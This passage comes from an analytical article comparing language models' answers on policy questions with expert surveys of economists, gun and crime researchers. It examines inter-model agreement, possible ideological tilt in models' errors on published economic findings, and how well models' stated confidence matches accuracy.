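The published figures support an even more cautious reading, because the margin of error they imply for Claude is wide enough to include a jump nearly as large as Gemini's. By a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent, a difference this large between the models would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

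The researchers also measured how closely each explanation repeated the statement's wording. Claude's explanations repeated it less for statements published after the training cutoff, which the researchers take as a further sign of reasoning. But it is hard to see why explanations would become more original just because the training text had ended. A change in the kind of statements the centre was publishing could also explain the result.

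### Models agree with one another

On average, pairs of models among the 15 gave the same answer to 69 per cent of the statements, while pairs of economists did so for 39 per cent. The gap was just as wide on the third of the statements that divided economists most, where pairs of models agreed 61 per cent of the time and pairs of economists 31 per cent. Models from the same company agreed only slightly more often than models from different companies, at 71 per cent against 69 per cent.

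Some of this agreement results from the models' narrow range of answers. Two models picking answers at random, each choosing "agree" 60 per cent of the time and the other answers as often as the average model does, would give the same answer to about 44 per cent of statements. Two economists picking at random in their own usual proportions would give the same answer to about 28 per cent. This difference accounts for roughly half of the 30-point gap. The rest looks like real similarity, since the correlation between two models' answers was 0.65, compared with 0.37 between two economists' votes.

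Models also sometimes agree with each other on an answer that differs from the modal vote, the economists' most common answer. On average a model matched the modal vote on 58 per cent of statements, so two models can both have matched it on at most about 58 per cent. Pairs of models agreed on 69 per cent, so on at least 11 per cent of statements they must have given the same answer as each other but a different one from the modal vote. Some of these differences are harmless, such as two models choosing "agree" where most economists strongly agreed. But someone who asks several chatbots about a tariff will get less independent confirmation than someone who asks several economists. Gürdal and Torul give the same warning to anyone who hopes to get varied advice by buying models from different companies.

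Models do not always agree this closely. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models answered a security survey in the role of individual experts. Different models rarely gave similar answers, and the same model often changed its answers when run again. The high agreement that Gürdal and Torul found may depend on their methods and topics. They removed most of the random variation between runs and gave every model the same role, and economists have published a great deal on most of the panel's topics.

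### Health, education and welfare

Gürdal and Torul found the widest gap between models and economists on health, education and welfare, where the models chose "agree" 72 per cent of the time and the economists 40 per cent. They describe the models' answers as near-uniform approval in a field where experts hold varied views.

The comparison again counts only "agree" answers and leaves out "strongly agree". If the economists strongly agreed and abstained as often on these 78 statements as they did overall, about 65 per cent of those who voted were on the "agree" side, and the gap is 7 points, not 32. The true proportions in this field may be different, but the 32-point figure is weak evidence that models approve of social programmes more than economists do. Agreeing can also mean criticising a programme, depending on how the centre worded the statement.

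### Guns

Surveys show that gun policy experts split into opposing camps. Smart, Morral and Schell (2021), in *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts*, combined two surveys by the research organisation RAND of 173 people, including academics, nominees of advocacy groups and congressional committee staff. Respondents rated 19 policies and estimated how each would affect ten outcomes, such as firearm homicides, suicides and the right to bear arms.

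Based on their ratings, the respondents fell into a group of 147 who favoured stricter gun laws and a group of 26 who favoured looser ones. The typical rating for a ban on "assault weapons" and large magazines was "very good policy" in the stricter group and "very bad policy" in the looser one. The groups also disagreed about basic facts. The typical respondent in the looser group thought that acquiring a gun lowers the owner's risk of dying by homicide by 25 per cent. The typical estimates in the stricter group were that it raises the owner's risk by 10 per cent and the risk to the owner's spouse or partner by 21 per cent.

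Both groups most wanted to reduce firearm homicides and suicides. *Survey of gun policy experts finds wide disagreement remains* (2021) attributes almost all of the difference in their ratings to different beliefs about what the policies would achieve. Milton Friedman's view that policy disputes come from differing predictions seems to fit gun experts better than it fits the labour economists whom Fuchs and colleagues surveyed. But people who favour a law may be more inclined to believe that it works, and it is hard to tell from a survey whether belief leads to support or support leads to belief.

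The most common vote would be a misleading benchmark here. The group of 147 would outvote the group of 26 on most questions, but Smart and colleagues chose respondents to capture competing views, and they warn that the group sizes don't indicate how many experts hold each view.

An expert's field also matters. Arthur Berg, John Lott and Gary Mauser surveyed 120 gun researchers for an article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Respondents rated how well each policy would reduce the murder rate, from 1 (not effective at all) to 10 (extremely effective).

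| Policy | Criminologists | Economists | Public health researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks on private gun sales | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Barring gun sales to people with convictions for violent misdemeanours | 4.3 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Letting teachers with permits carry concealed guns | 4.4 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Legalising drugs, so that gangs no longer supply illegal guns | 4.1 | 6.3 | 3.2 |

Economists' and public health researchers' rankings of the policies were nearly unrelated and partly opposite. Only 30 per cent of the public health researchers replied, compared with 74 per cent of the economists, and Lott is a prominent advocate of the view that more guns mean less crime. The survey is therefore an uncertain guide to any one field, but it shows why a model tested on gun policy could look left-leaning if it follows public health journals and right-leaning if it follows these economists,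 even though it would be repeating experts either way.

### Crime

For crime, the nearest counterpart to the Clark Center panel is the Criminal Justice Expert Panel, a group of scholars from several disciplines and countries. Doleac and Harvey (2021) describe its first poll in *Policing and public safety*. Members rate their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale and their confidence from 0 to 10.

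One statement was that increasing police budgets would improve public safety. Shawn Bushway of RAND called it "a settled issue" and wrote that more police means less crime. John MacDonald of the University of Pennsylvania would have strongly agreed if the money went to hiring officers, but said it could also go to pay or pensions. Anna Harvey, one of the panel's founders, noted that bigger budgets reduce homicides but also lead to more arrests for minor offences, which may harm public safety. A model could agree or disagree with the statement for good reasons, so anyone testing it would have to consider its explanation as well as its answer.

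A later poll published by the Niskanen Center asked about three ways to reduce gun violence. The first was targeted enforcement, meaning "hot spot" policing and similar efforts aimed at the people and places with the most gun crime. The second was focused deterrence, in which police warn people at high risk of offending and offer support to those who stop. The third was violence interruption, in which outreach workers mediate conflicts without the police. Aaron Chalfin of the University of Pennsylvania thought targeted enforcement had the strongest evidence. On violence interruption, Jennifer Doleac wrote, "We basically have no idea if it works."

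*Incoherence in policy preferences for gun violence reduction* (Wheeler, 2021) checked whether the 39 members' answers followed the strength of the evidence. There were more than 50 randomised trials of hot spot policing and about 20 non-randomised studies of focused deterrence. For violence interruption, Wheeler knew of a review covering only five studies. Wheeler argues that a member who went by this evidence should not rate violence interruption above focused deterrence, or focused deterrence above hot spot policing. The answers of 29 members were consistent with this ranking. Three members rejected both police-led strategies but agreed that violence interruption would work.

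Wheeler's test is stricter than the poll, which asked whether each strategy would reduce gun violence, not how many studies supported it. Someone could reasonably expect a little-studied programme to work well. Wheeler argues more convincingly that some members rejected policing because of gaps in the evidence but accepted violence interruption on thinner evidence. If experts do this, a model that reproduces their answers will also reproduce the inconsistency.

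In *Comparing Criminologists' Views on Crime and Justice Issues*, Griffin, Pason and colleagues (2018) found that criminologists also tended to hold more liberal positions than the public. They asked criminologists the questions that the polling company Gallup asks Americans every year. A model that matched criminologists would therefore seem left-leaning to many users. But the research on policing does not always favour the left, so police budgets and hot-spot policing, like rent control, would make a good test of whether a model follows expert consensus or a political slant.

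### Drugs, immigration and climate

The available surveys on drugs mostly measure harm. *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* reports how German addiction physicians ranked substances by the damage they do to users and others. *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* includes a model, but directly compares it with students rather than specialists. ChatGPT and the students agreed that heroin, crack cocaine and fentanyl do the most harm to users, but ChatGPT rated alcohol as more harmful than the students did, and cannabis and psychedelics as less harmful. The article also lists five earlier expert rankings that largely agreed with one another, but the same senior researcher took part in all five, so they don't independently confirm a consensus. A ranking of harms also doesn't settle whether a government should ban a drug, because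 a ban has its own drawbacks and may not reduce use.

Economists have voted on some of the economic effects of immigration, so researchers can check models' claims about wages and incomes against those votes. The votes cannot show how many refugees a country ought to accept. Researchers have also tried this kind of comparison outside the Clark Center's polls. *Comparing advice on climate policy* asked ChatGPT questions from a global survey of experts, including questions about which policy instruments to use.

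No published study appears to compare language models with RAND's gun experts or the Criminal Justice Expert Panel. Researchers could do so without choosing a single right answer, for example by asking a model how much universal background checks would change firearm homicides and comparing its estimate with those of both RAND groups. The typical expert in the stricter group expected a fall of 10 per cent, while the typical expert in the looser group expected less than half that. An answer that gave only one of these figures would favour one side of a dispute the experts have not resolved.

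## Whether errors about policy effects favour one side

A model can agree with economists most of the time and still make most of its mistakes in one direction. Someone who asked it about health insurance, taxes and wages might get several wrong forecasts, all of which made government action look better than it is. Chupilkin's experiment could not detect this, because he supplied the forecasts himself. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models predicted the findings of published studies more accurately when those findings suited one ideological outlook.

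### From 10,490 findings to 878

The findings come from *EconCausal*, which draws on 2,595 studies from eight leading economics and finance journals. Each finding includes a cause, an outcome, a short description of the setting, and whether the cause raised the outcome, lowered it, had no statistically significant effect or had mixed effects. Language models extracted the findings, and economists approved 87 per cent of a sample of those that passed the final filter.

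Most of these findings have no political side. Economists of any outlook expect a jump in oil prices to raise inflation. But they disagree about some effects, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring. Market-oriented economists expect it to, while intervention-oriented economists do not. To identify such findings, Lee and colleagues asked four models, from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families, which result each outlook would predict. They gave the models the study's title, which sometimes hints at the result, but not the result itself. They counted a finding as contested if the models' majority answer differed between the two outlooks.

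That left 1,056 contested findings, a tenth of the total. In 178 of them, the study's result matched neither prediction, for example when one side expected a rise, the other expected a fall, and the study found no effect. In the remaining 878, the intervention-oriented prediction was right in 507 (57.7 per cent) and the market-oriented one in 371 (42.3 per cent).

Two economics professors checked 126 of the classifications; one accepted 94 per cent of them and the other 98 per cent. They saw each classification before judging it, which probably made them more lenient than if they had worked out the two predictions themselves.

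### Accuracy on each side

Each of the 20 models read the setting, the cause and the outcome, and chose one of the four results. Thirteen models were closed (available only through the company's service) and seven were open (downloadable by anyone). The closed models were right on 72.5 per cent of the findings that favoured the intervention side and 64.1 per cent of those that favoured the market side. The table gives these figures for some of the models. The last column is positive when a model's mistakes lean toward the intervention side.

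| Model | Right when the intervention side was right | Right when the market side was right | Gap (points) | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 55.8% | +12.8 | +6.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
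| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3 8B (open) | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| Average of 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3 |
| Average of 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3 |

Seventeen of the 20 models did better when the intervention side was right. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all by small margins. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better when the intervention side was right, so the exceptions don't reflect a trait shared by all Claude models. Grok 3 mini also did better when that side was right, by 16.6 points, so Elon Musk's politics don't predict the results for Grok.

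Rewording the instructions made little difference. Lee and colleagues tried five other wordings on 16 of the models, and the average gap stayed between about 7 and 10 points for closed models and between 13 and 15 for open ones. Showing a model one solved example first did not reliably remove the gap either.

The gap was 20.2 points in health care and 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 in trade. Lee and colleagues suggest that models respond more unevenly where the role of the state is politically prominent. They may be right, but the trade figure rests on only 38 contested findings. If those split between the two sides in the same proportion as the whole set, about 16 favoured the market side, and if every model got just one of these wrong, accuracy on that side would fall by about 6 points.

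Closed models were also less accurate on contested findings, getting 60.8 per cent of the 1,056 right, compared with 74.5 per cent of the uncontested ones. Much of that drop comes from the 178 contested findings that matched neither prediction. The published averages imply that closed models got about a fifth of those right and about 69 per cent of the other 878. In *EconCausal*'s own tests, accuracy was 78 per cent when a study had found an increase, 64 per cent when it had found a decrease and 19 per cent when it had found no significant effect. Models seem to answer very rarely that a policy had no effect. This error favours neither political side, but it leads models to exaggerate both the benefits and the harms of policies.

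### What a forecaster without a tilt would score

The gap between the two sides can arise even without a tilt toward government action. The intervention-oriented prediction was right more often than the market-oriented one, so a good forecaster should also give it more often.

Suppose a model always predicts either the intervention-oriented or the market-oriented result, predicts the intervention-oriented one exactly 507 times, and gets 75 per cent of the 507 intervention-side findings right. It then gets 380 of those findings right and 127 wrong. Its remaining 127 intervention-oriented predictions must be wrong answers on market-side findings, so it gets 244 of the 371 market-side findings right, or 66 per cent.

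| | Model predicts the intervention side | Model predicts the market side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study supports the intervention side | 380 | 127 | 507 |
| Study supports the market side | 127 | 244 | 371 |
| Total | 507 | 371 | 878 |

This imaginary model is 9 points less accurate on market-side findings than on intervention-side findings, a slightly larger gap than the average closed model's, although its answers favour the intervention side no more often than the studies do. It makes the same number of mistakes in each direction, but they lower its accuracy more on the market side because there are fewer market-side findings.

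The same reasoning gives the gap to expect from any such forecaster:

expected gap = error rate on intervention-side findings × (507 ÷ 371 − 1)

Across all 20 models, the error rate on intervention-side findings was 29.7 per cent, so the expected gap is 10.9 points, and the actual gap was 10.5. The calculation is too rough to expect such a close match, because real models could also answer "no effect" or "mixed", but the result shows that the gap alone is not evidence of a political slant.

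Lee and colleagues report two other figures that are better suited to the question. When a model's answer matched one of the two predictions, it was the intervention-oriented one 59.5 per cent of the time, against 57.7 per cent for the studies. They also compare the mistakes themselves:

direction of errors = 100 × (errors toward the intervention side − errors toward the market side) ÷ all errors

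The imaginary model scores zero on this measure. The closed models averaged +2.3, so a typical closed model made about six more mistakes toward the intervention side than toward the market side, out of roughly 270 mistakes. The open models averaged +7.3, or about 26 more out of 350. Fifteen of the 20 models had a positive score, but several scores were close to zero.

A small positive score can arise without ideology. A forecaster who only wants to be right guesses the more common answer when the description gives no clue, and so gives that answer more often than it is true.

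People who use a model also see only its answer and don't know which side the evidence supports. In the example, 75 per cent of the intervention-oriented answers are right, compared with 66 per cent of the market-oriented ones. A reader who had heard that models are less accurate when the market side is right might discount every answer in favour of intervention, even though those answers are more reliable.

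### The matched sample

Lee and colleagues also considered whether the gap arose because market-side findings are harder to predict, rather than from political slant. They had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of all 878 findings from 1 to 5, then paired findings from the two sides that had the same rating and came from the same field, which gave 352 findings on each side. The gap hardly changed, at 69.0 per cent for the intervention side and 59.5 per cent for the market side, and the same 17 models did better on the intervention side.

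Balancing the sample to include as many market-side findings as intervention-side ones does not rule out the base-rate explanation. The researchers dropped some findings from the count and kept the models' original answers. Removing findings at random from a group leaves the accuracy on that group roughly unchanged, so the imaginary model would still be right on about 75 per cent of one side and 66 per cent of the other.

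After matching, with 352 findings on each side, the hypothetical model would make about 88 errors toward the market and 120 toward intervention, so its score would rise from zero to about +15. In the real results, the number of models whose errors leaned toward intervention rose from 15 to 18 after matching, as expected. Matching is therefore decent evidence that difficulty does not explain the gap, though the ratings come from only one model, but it does not account for the base rate.

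Models predict increases better than decreases, and one side's findings may include a larger share of increases than the other's. Lee and colleagues estimated the odds of a correct answer while controlling for the model, the field, the difficulty and the study's result. The odds were still about 1.5 times as high for intervention-side findings. This check has the same limit. In the imaginary example, the odds are 3 to 1 on one side and slightly under 2 to 1 on the other, a similar ratio of about 1.6.

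A better test would be to have the models give a probability for each finding. A model would be biased toward intervention if pro-intervention findings turned out to be true less often than it predicted and pro-market findings more often, regardless of how many findings favoured each side.

### Models with a real tilt

Some models do seem to lean to one side, although the averages don't show it. Qwen3 8B scored +16.9 on the direction of errors, Grok 3 mini +14.5 and Llama 3.3 70B +12.5, all too large to attribute to the base rate.

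Tuning may be why Qwen's errors favour one side. Lee and colleagues compared two Qwen models before and after the company tuned them to follow instructions. The untuned versions already had accuracy gaps of about 10 and 11.5 points, but their errors were almost evenly balanced, with scores of +1.9 and −2.0. After tuning, the scores rose to +16.9 and +9.6. This fits Rozado's finding that untuned models lean left only slightly and chat models more clearly, although two models from one company are a narrow basis for a general claim.

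Some of the stronger models lean the other way, toward the market. Claude Opus 4.6 was about equally accurate on both sides, but because there were more intervention-side findings to get wrong, it made about 27 more errors toward the market than toward intervention, out of roughly 265. Errors by Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model in the test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also leaned toward the market.

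Lee and colleagues found that older models mostly fall on the intervention side and that the most recent ones have moved toward the market side. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so later models may favour neither side, or may favour the market. The evidence does not support a general warning that language models overstate the benefits of government action.

### Whether the published findings are themselves tilted

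All of this scoring treats the published study as the truth. If journals favour results that support government intervention, some of the market-oriented answers that Lee and colleagues marked wrong were correct. A model that had learned the journals' bias would then appear unbiased, because the test measures only departures from the literature. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that selection in what researchers study and publish may have skewed their set of findings.

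There is reasonable evidence that economists' politics correlate with their results. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) trained a program to predict economists' politics from the phrases in their academic articles. They started with economists who had donated to political campaigns or signed petitions, then extended the predictions to the rest of the profession (Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu, 2022, an earlier draft). They compared the predictions with published estimates of quantities such as how much reported income falls when top tax rates rise. Economists whom the program placed on the left tended to publish estimates that favoured intervention. The best top tax rate is 77 per cent using the most left-wing authors' estimate of the response to taxes, and 60 per cent using the most right-wing authors' estimate.

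That is a large difference for policy, but it compares the two extremes, and the researchers say they cannot establish what causes the link. Economists might also choose a party because of their findings. A California study of voter registrations, cited in the draft, found 2.8 Democrats for every Republican in economics. If politics influences estimates, a profession with that balance would produce somewhat more results that favour intervention.

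Other measures suggest that the lean differs between fields. ProMarket's *Is Social Science Research Politically Biased* (2023) summarises a study that measured the political lean of research by which think tanks cited it, and found that economics leaned left and finance leaned right. Since *EconCausal* draws on journals in both fields, these leans may partly cancel. *The ideological orientation of academic social science research 1960–2024* (2026) used language models to classify about 600,000 abstracts. Roughly 90 per cent of the politically relevant ones leaned left, though economic content did so less consistently than social and cultural content. Because it relied on language models, the study is weak evidence in a dispute about whether they misjudge such matters.

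The published record could also favour one side because of the subjects economists choose, even if every study is correct. *Measuring Efficiency and Equity Framing in Economics Research*, which covers 27,464 articles, reports that economists wrote more about equity after 1990, especially when they evaluated policies. A study of whether a health programme helped poor families may be more likely to favour intervention than a study of the same programme's effect on work incentives. If journals publish more of the first kind, a larger share of the results in a collection like *EconCausal* will favour intervention.

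An experiment seemed to show that immigration researchers' politics directly influenced their results. In it, 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) compared the teams' results with the views on immigration that the researchers had stated beforehand. Among the estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9 per cent were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8 per cent for pro-immigration teams. Borjas and Breznau trace most of the difference to the statistical methods each team chose.

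This result may be due to a coding error. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but found that the error had effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. When they corrected it, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

The published record may lean somewhat toward intervention, but nobody has shown how much of the 57.7 per cent reflects that lean and how much reflects the policies' actual effects. The lean makes little practical difference to users in fields with many good studies, but it could matter substantially where a few politically similar researchers have produced most of the estimates.

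### Chicago and Harvard

Another way to look for a tilt is to ask which economists the models resemble. Economists have long called market-oriented departments such as Chicago's "freshwater" and more interventionist ones on the coasts, such as Harvard's and MIT's, "saltwater". Gordon and Dahl found no such camps in the Clark Center panel's early votes. Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, reanalysed the panel with nearly 200 questions. They found that panelists' answers lined up along a scale from state to market, and that panelists' positions on it were related to their departments and political parties, but that they did not form separate factions.

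Gürdal and Torul used these schools to examine the 15 models they had tested on the panel's statements. They compared each model's vote with every economist's response to the same statement and estimated:

match (1 if the votes are the same, 0 if not) = effect of a Nobel prize + effect of Chicago or Hoover + effect of Harvard, MIT or Berkeley + effect of the statement

Hoover, a research institution at Stanford, has a market-oriented reputation. The equation controls for the statement, so an easy question cannot make a model look close to one school. The table gives the estimates in percentage points, relative to panelists with no Nobel prize and none of these affiliations.

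| Model | Nobel laureates | Chicago or Hoover | Harvard, MIT or Berkeley | Chicago or Hoover minus Harvard, MIT or Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.7 | +3.8 | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.9 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | +2.1 | +2.2 | +1.0 | +1.2 |

Gürdal and Torul report a "Freshwater Bias" in 13 of the 15 models. That count compares matches with Chicago and Hoover panelists to matches with panelists outside both schools. Only 10 of the 15 models matched Chicago and Hoover panelists more often than those from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, and the differences are small. The largest, Claude's, is about one extra match in 50 statements. It is also the only difference clearly larger than chance would produce, according to a rough calculation that treats the two estimates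 as independent.

Factors other than ideology could explain effects of this size. The equation includes roughly 8,000 cases in which an economist had no opinion or didn't answer, which could not match any model. If Chicago and Hoover economists answered 3 per cent more of the statements, and a model matched half of those extra answers, the school would gain 1.5 points without agreeing with the model any more often when they answered. Economists who are usually in the majority will also match any model that follows the majority, whatever their school.

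Thirteen of the 15 models matched Nobel laureates slightly but significantly more often than other panelists, though the same doubts apply to this result. Gürdal and Torul suspect that training text gives extra weight to famous economists. That is plausible, since laureates write and give interviews more than most economists, but they might also answer more of the statements or hold more conventional views. Most of the models in the table also matched American panelists more often than European ones, by 3.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. Grok 4.1 showed no significant difference.

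### Simulated economists

Gürdal and Torul found the opposite lean in the models' reasoning. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a justification for every statement in the role of each of three economists. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley represented the interventionist tradition, and John Cochrane of Hoover represented the market-oriented one. Software then scored each justification on the panel's five-point scale, much as it had scored the models' own explanations, and the researchers measured each model's distance from each simulated economist.

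The models' average position was 1.10 from the simulated Acemoglu, 1.12 from Saez and 1.16 from Cochrane. Ten models were closest to Acemoglu, four to Saez, and only Grok 4.1 to Cochrane. These distances are so similar that the ranking is weak evidence of how the models reason.

The lean was clearer on the 346 statements where the simulated Acemoglu and Cochrane were at least two steps apart. There the researchers calculated:

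lean = average distance from Acemoglu − average distance from Cochrane

Fourteen of the 15 models had a negative number, which means they were closer to Acemoglu than to Cochrane. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 leaned furthest towards Acemoglu, matching his position on about 55 per cent of these statements and Cochrane's on about 30 per cent.

Much depends on whether the simulated economists resemble the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the 15 models under test, wrote both the simulated economists and the sample justifications that the software used to place texts on the scale. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that these justifications may favour Claude models. Claude may also have caricatured the economists. If it gave Cochrane more extreme opinions than he holds, nearly every moderate answer would be closer to Acemoglu. The simulated Cochrane and Saez were at least three steps apart on 24 per cent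 of all statements, and the correlation between their answers was only 0.14, compared with an average of 0.37 between two real panelists. Economists from rival traditions are likely to differ more than average, so this does not prove caricature, but it makes checking the simulated answers against real votes more important.

The panel's own majority might also be closer to the simulated Acemoglu, in which case a model that agreed perfectly with the economists would show the same lean. Scoring the real panel on the same 346 statements would show whether it is.

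In an appendix, Gürdal and Torul looked for the economist on the panel whose votes correlated best with each model's, and neither school stands out. The best match was Raj Chetty of Harvard for eight of the 15 models and Luigi Zingales of Chicago for DeepSeek Reasoner. When they used the models' explanations instead of their votes, the best match for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Flash was Chad Syverson, also of Chicago.

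## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Even a model with no political slant will get some policy effects wrong, and most users cannot tell which ones. Stated confidence, the number a model gives for how likely its answer is to be right, could help them decide which answers to check, but only if the model is right more often when that number is higher.

### Two measures of calibration

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort a model's answers into groups with similar stated confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

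expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of the answers × gap between its average confidence and its accuracy)

The Brier score takes the answers one at a time:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Lower is better on both measures, and zero is perfect. Someone who gives 50 per cent confidence to every answer always gets a Brier score of 0.25.

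Suppose a model answers 20 questions about policy. It is 90 per cent confident in ten answers, of which eight are right, and 60 per cent confident in the other ten, of which six are right. The first ten have a gap of 10 points and the rest have none, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The Brier score is

(8 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 20 = 0.205

Suppose another model also gets 14 of the 20 right but gives 70 per cent confidence every time. Its expected calibration error is zero, but its confidence is no help in choosing which answers to check. Its Brier score is 0.21, slightly worse than the first model's, because the Brier score also improves when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

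### Confidence on the economists' polls

Gürdal and Torul put the Clark Center's statements to 15 models and asked for a confidence score from 1 to 10 with each answer. They treated a score of 7, for example, as 70 per cent confidence, and counted an answer as right if it exactly matched the economists' modal vote. The table also gives the near-match rate, which includes answers one step away from that vote.

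| | Average confidence | Exact match | Near match | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 64% | 96% | 0.061 | 0.238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 59% | 97% | 0.101 | 0.247 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 61% | 94% | 0.192 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 73% | 52% | 85% | 0.212 | 0.296 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84% | 45% | 78% | 0.391 | 0.396 |
| Economists | 58% | 52% | – | 0.218 | 0.321 |

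All 15 models were more confident than their exact-match rates justified, by margins from 4 points for GPT-5.2 to 39 for Grok 4.1. All except Grok 4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku still had a lower expected calibration error than the economists. Writing out long reasoning before answering did not seem to improve calibration, since DeepSeek's two reasoning models had errors of 0.197 and 0.212, compared with 0.133 for its ordinary chat model.

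Gürdal and Torul still describe several models as severely miscalibrated. They explain that the models are well calibrated on questions economists have largely settled, and these questions dominate the average. On the most contested groups of statements, the rate of exact matches falls sharply while confidence stays high.

The models also look worse on Brier scores than in the comparison with economists. All 15 would have scored better by stating their own exact-match rate as their confidence every time. For GPT-5.2, a constant 64 per cent would have given a Brier score of about 0.232, compared with its actual 0.238. Its confidence did not distinguish correct from incorrect answers well enough to make up for its miscalibration.

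### Confidence when economists disagree

A good adviser would be less sure about a policy on which specialists are split. To see whether the models were, Gürdal and Torul estimated for each one:

stated confidence (from 0 to 1) = constant + b × standard deviation of the economists' votes

The value of b was −0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −0.07 for Grok 4.1. The standard deviation was about 0.3 higher for the statement on the minimum wage and jobs than for the one on New York's land-use rules, so confidence should be lower on the minimum wage statement, by about 7.5 percentage points for Claude and about 2 for Grok. A user would barely notice either difference on a scale from 1 to 10.

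For some models, answers given with higher confidence were more likely to match. Each extra point of confidence was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the chance of an exact match for Grok 4, and about 7 for GPT-5.1. The researchers found no detectable relationship for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude 3 Haiku. No model was, on average, more than 0.57 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

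On the third of statements that divided economists most, confidence became more informative for several models. An extra point of confidence went with a rise in the chance of a match of about 17 percentage points for Grok 4, 12 for GPT-4o and 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This qualifies the charge of severe miscalibration. These models may still be too confident on contested questions overall, but their higher-scored answers were more likely to match. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, the scores were almost useless on these statements too.

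One reason is that some models use very little of the scale. Gürdal and Torul measured this with Shannon entropy, which is higher when someone spreads their scores more evenly over more values. Claude 3 Haiku's entropy was 1.07 bits, equivalent to using about two scores equally often (2^1.07 ≈ 2.1). The equivalent was about three scores for Grok 4.1, five for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine for the economists. But the economists' figure pools 179 people with different habits, so an individual economist may use far fewer.

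The researchers also checked whether the models' stated confidence matched their reasoning. Their software had estimated how probable each of the five answers was, based on each short explanation. A model would be expected to report low confidence when its explanation fits "agree" and "disagree" about equally well. For 12 of the 15 models, confidence had no significant correlation with how ambiguous the explanation was. Two Gemini models had weak correlations in the expected direction, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more confident when its explanation was more ambiguous.

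Gürdal and Torul conclude that the confidence scores come from a mechanism largely separate from the reasoning. The evidence is too weak to establish this, because the software may have misread the short explanations, and a noisy measure of ambiguity could hide a connection between reasoning and confidence.

### What counts as a right answer

The prompt included the instruction "report your confidence from 1-10" but did not define the scale. A rating of 7 may therefore reflect the strength of the research rather than the model's estimated chance of matching the most common vote. The difference matters most on contested questions. On the minimum wage and jobs, for example, the most common answer led by one economist's vote, so some of the miscalibration on contested statements comes from treating a narrow plurality as the truth.

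Stated confidence often doesn't behave like a probability, even when a question has one right answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of four answers to multiple-choice questions. Only one answer could be right, so the four figures should have added up to 100 per cent. When the answers were presented as the model's own, the average total was between about 198 and 315 per cent, depending on the measure of confidence. It fell to between 135 and 243 per cent when the same kinds of answers were presented as the user's. So a model that states 80 per cent confidence in one answer may give the alternatives more than 20 per cent between them.

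Exact match also counts "agree" as an error when most economists strongly agreed. Under near match, which accepts any answer within one step of the modal vote, 14 of the 15 models would look underconfident. GPT-5.2's average confidence was 67 per cent, for example, while 96 per cent of its answers were near matches. Only Grok 4.1 would still look overconfident, at 84 per cent confidence and 78 per cent accuracy.

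But near match is too lenient. A fairer test would measure whether the model took the economists' side, and its results would probably fall between the two measures. Until someone runs that test, the polls show clearly that Grok 4.1 is overconfident, but not whether most other models are overconfident or underconfident. More lenient scoring doesn't always remove the mismatch between confidence and correctness. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) still found one after accepting answers within a set tolerance when models scored texts on 14 social science concepts.

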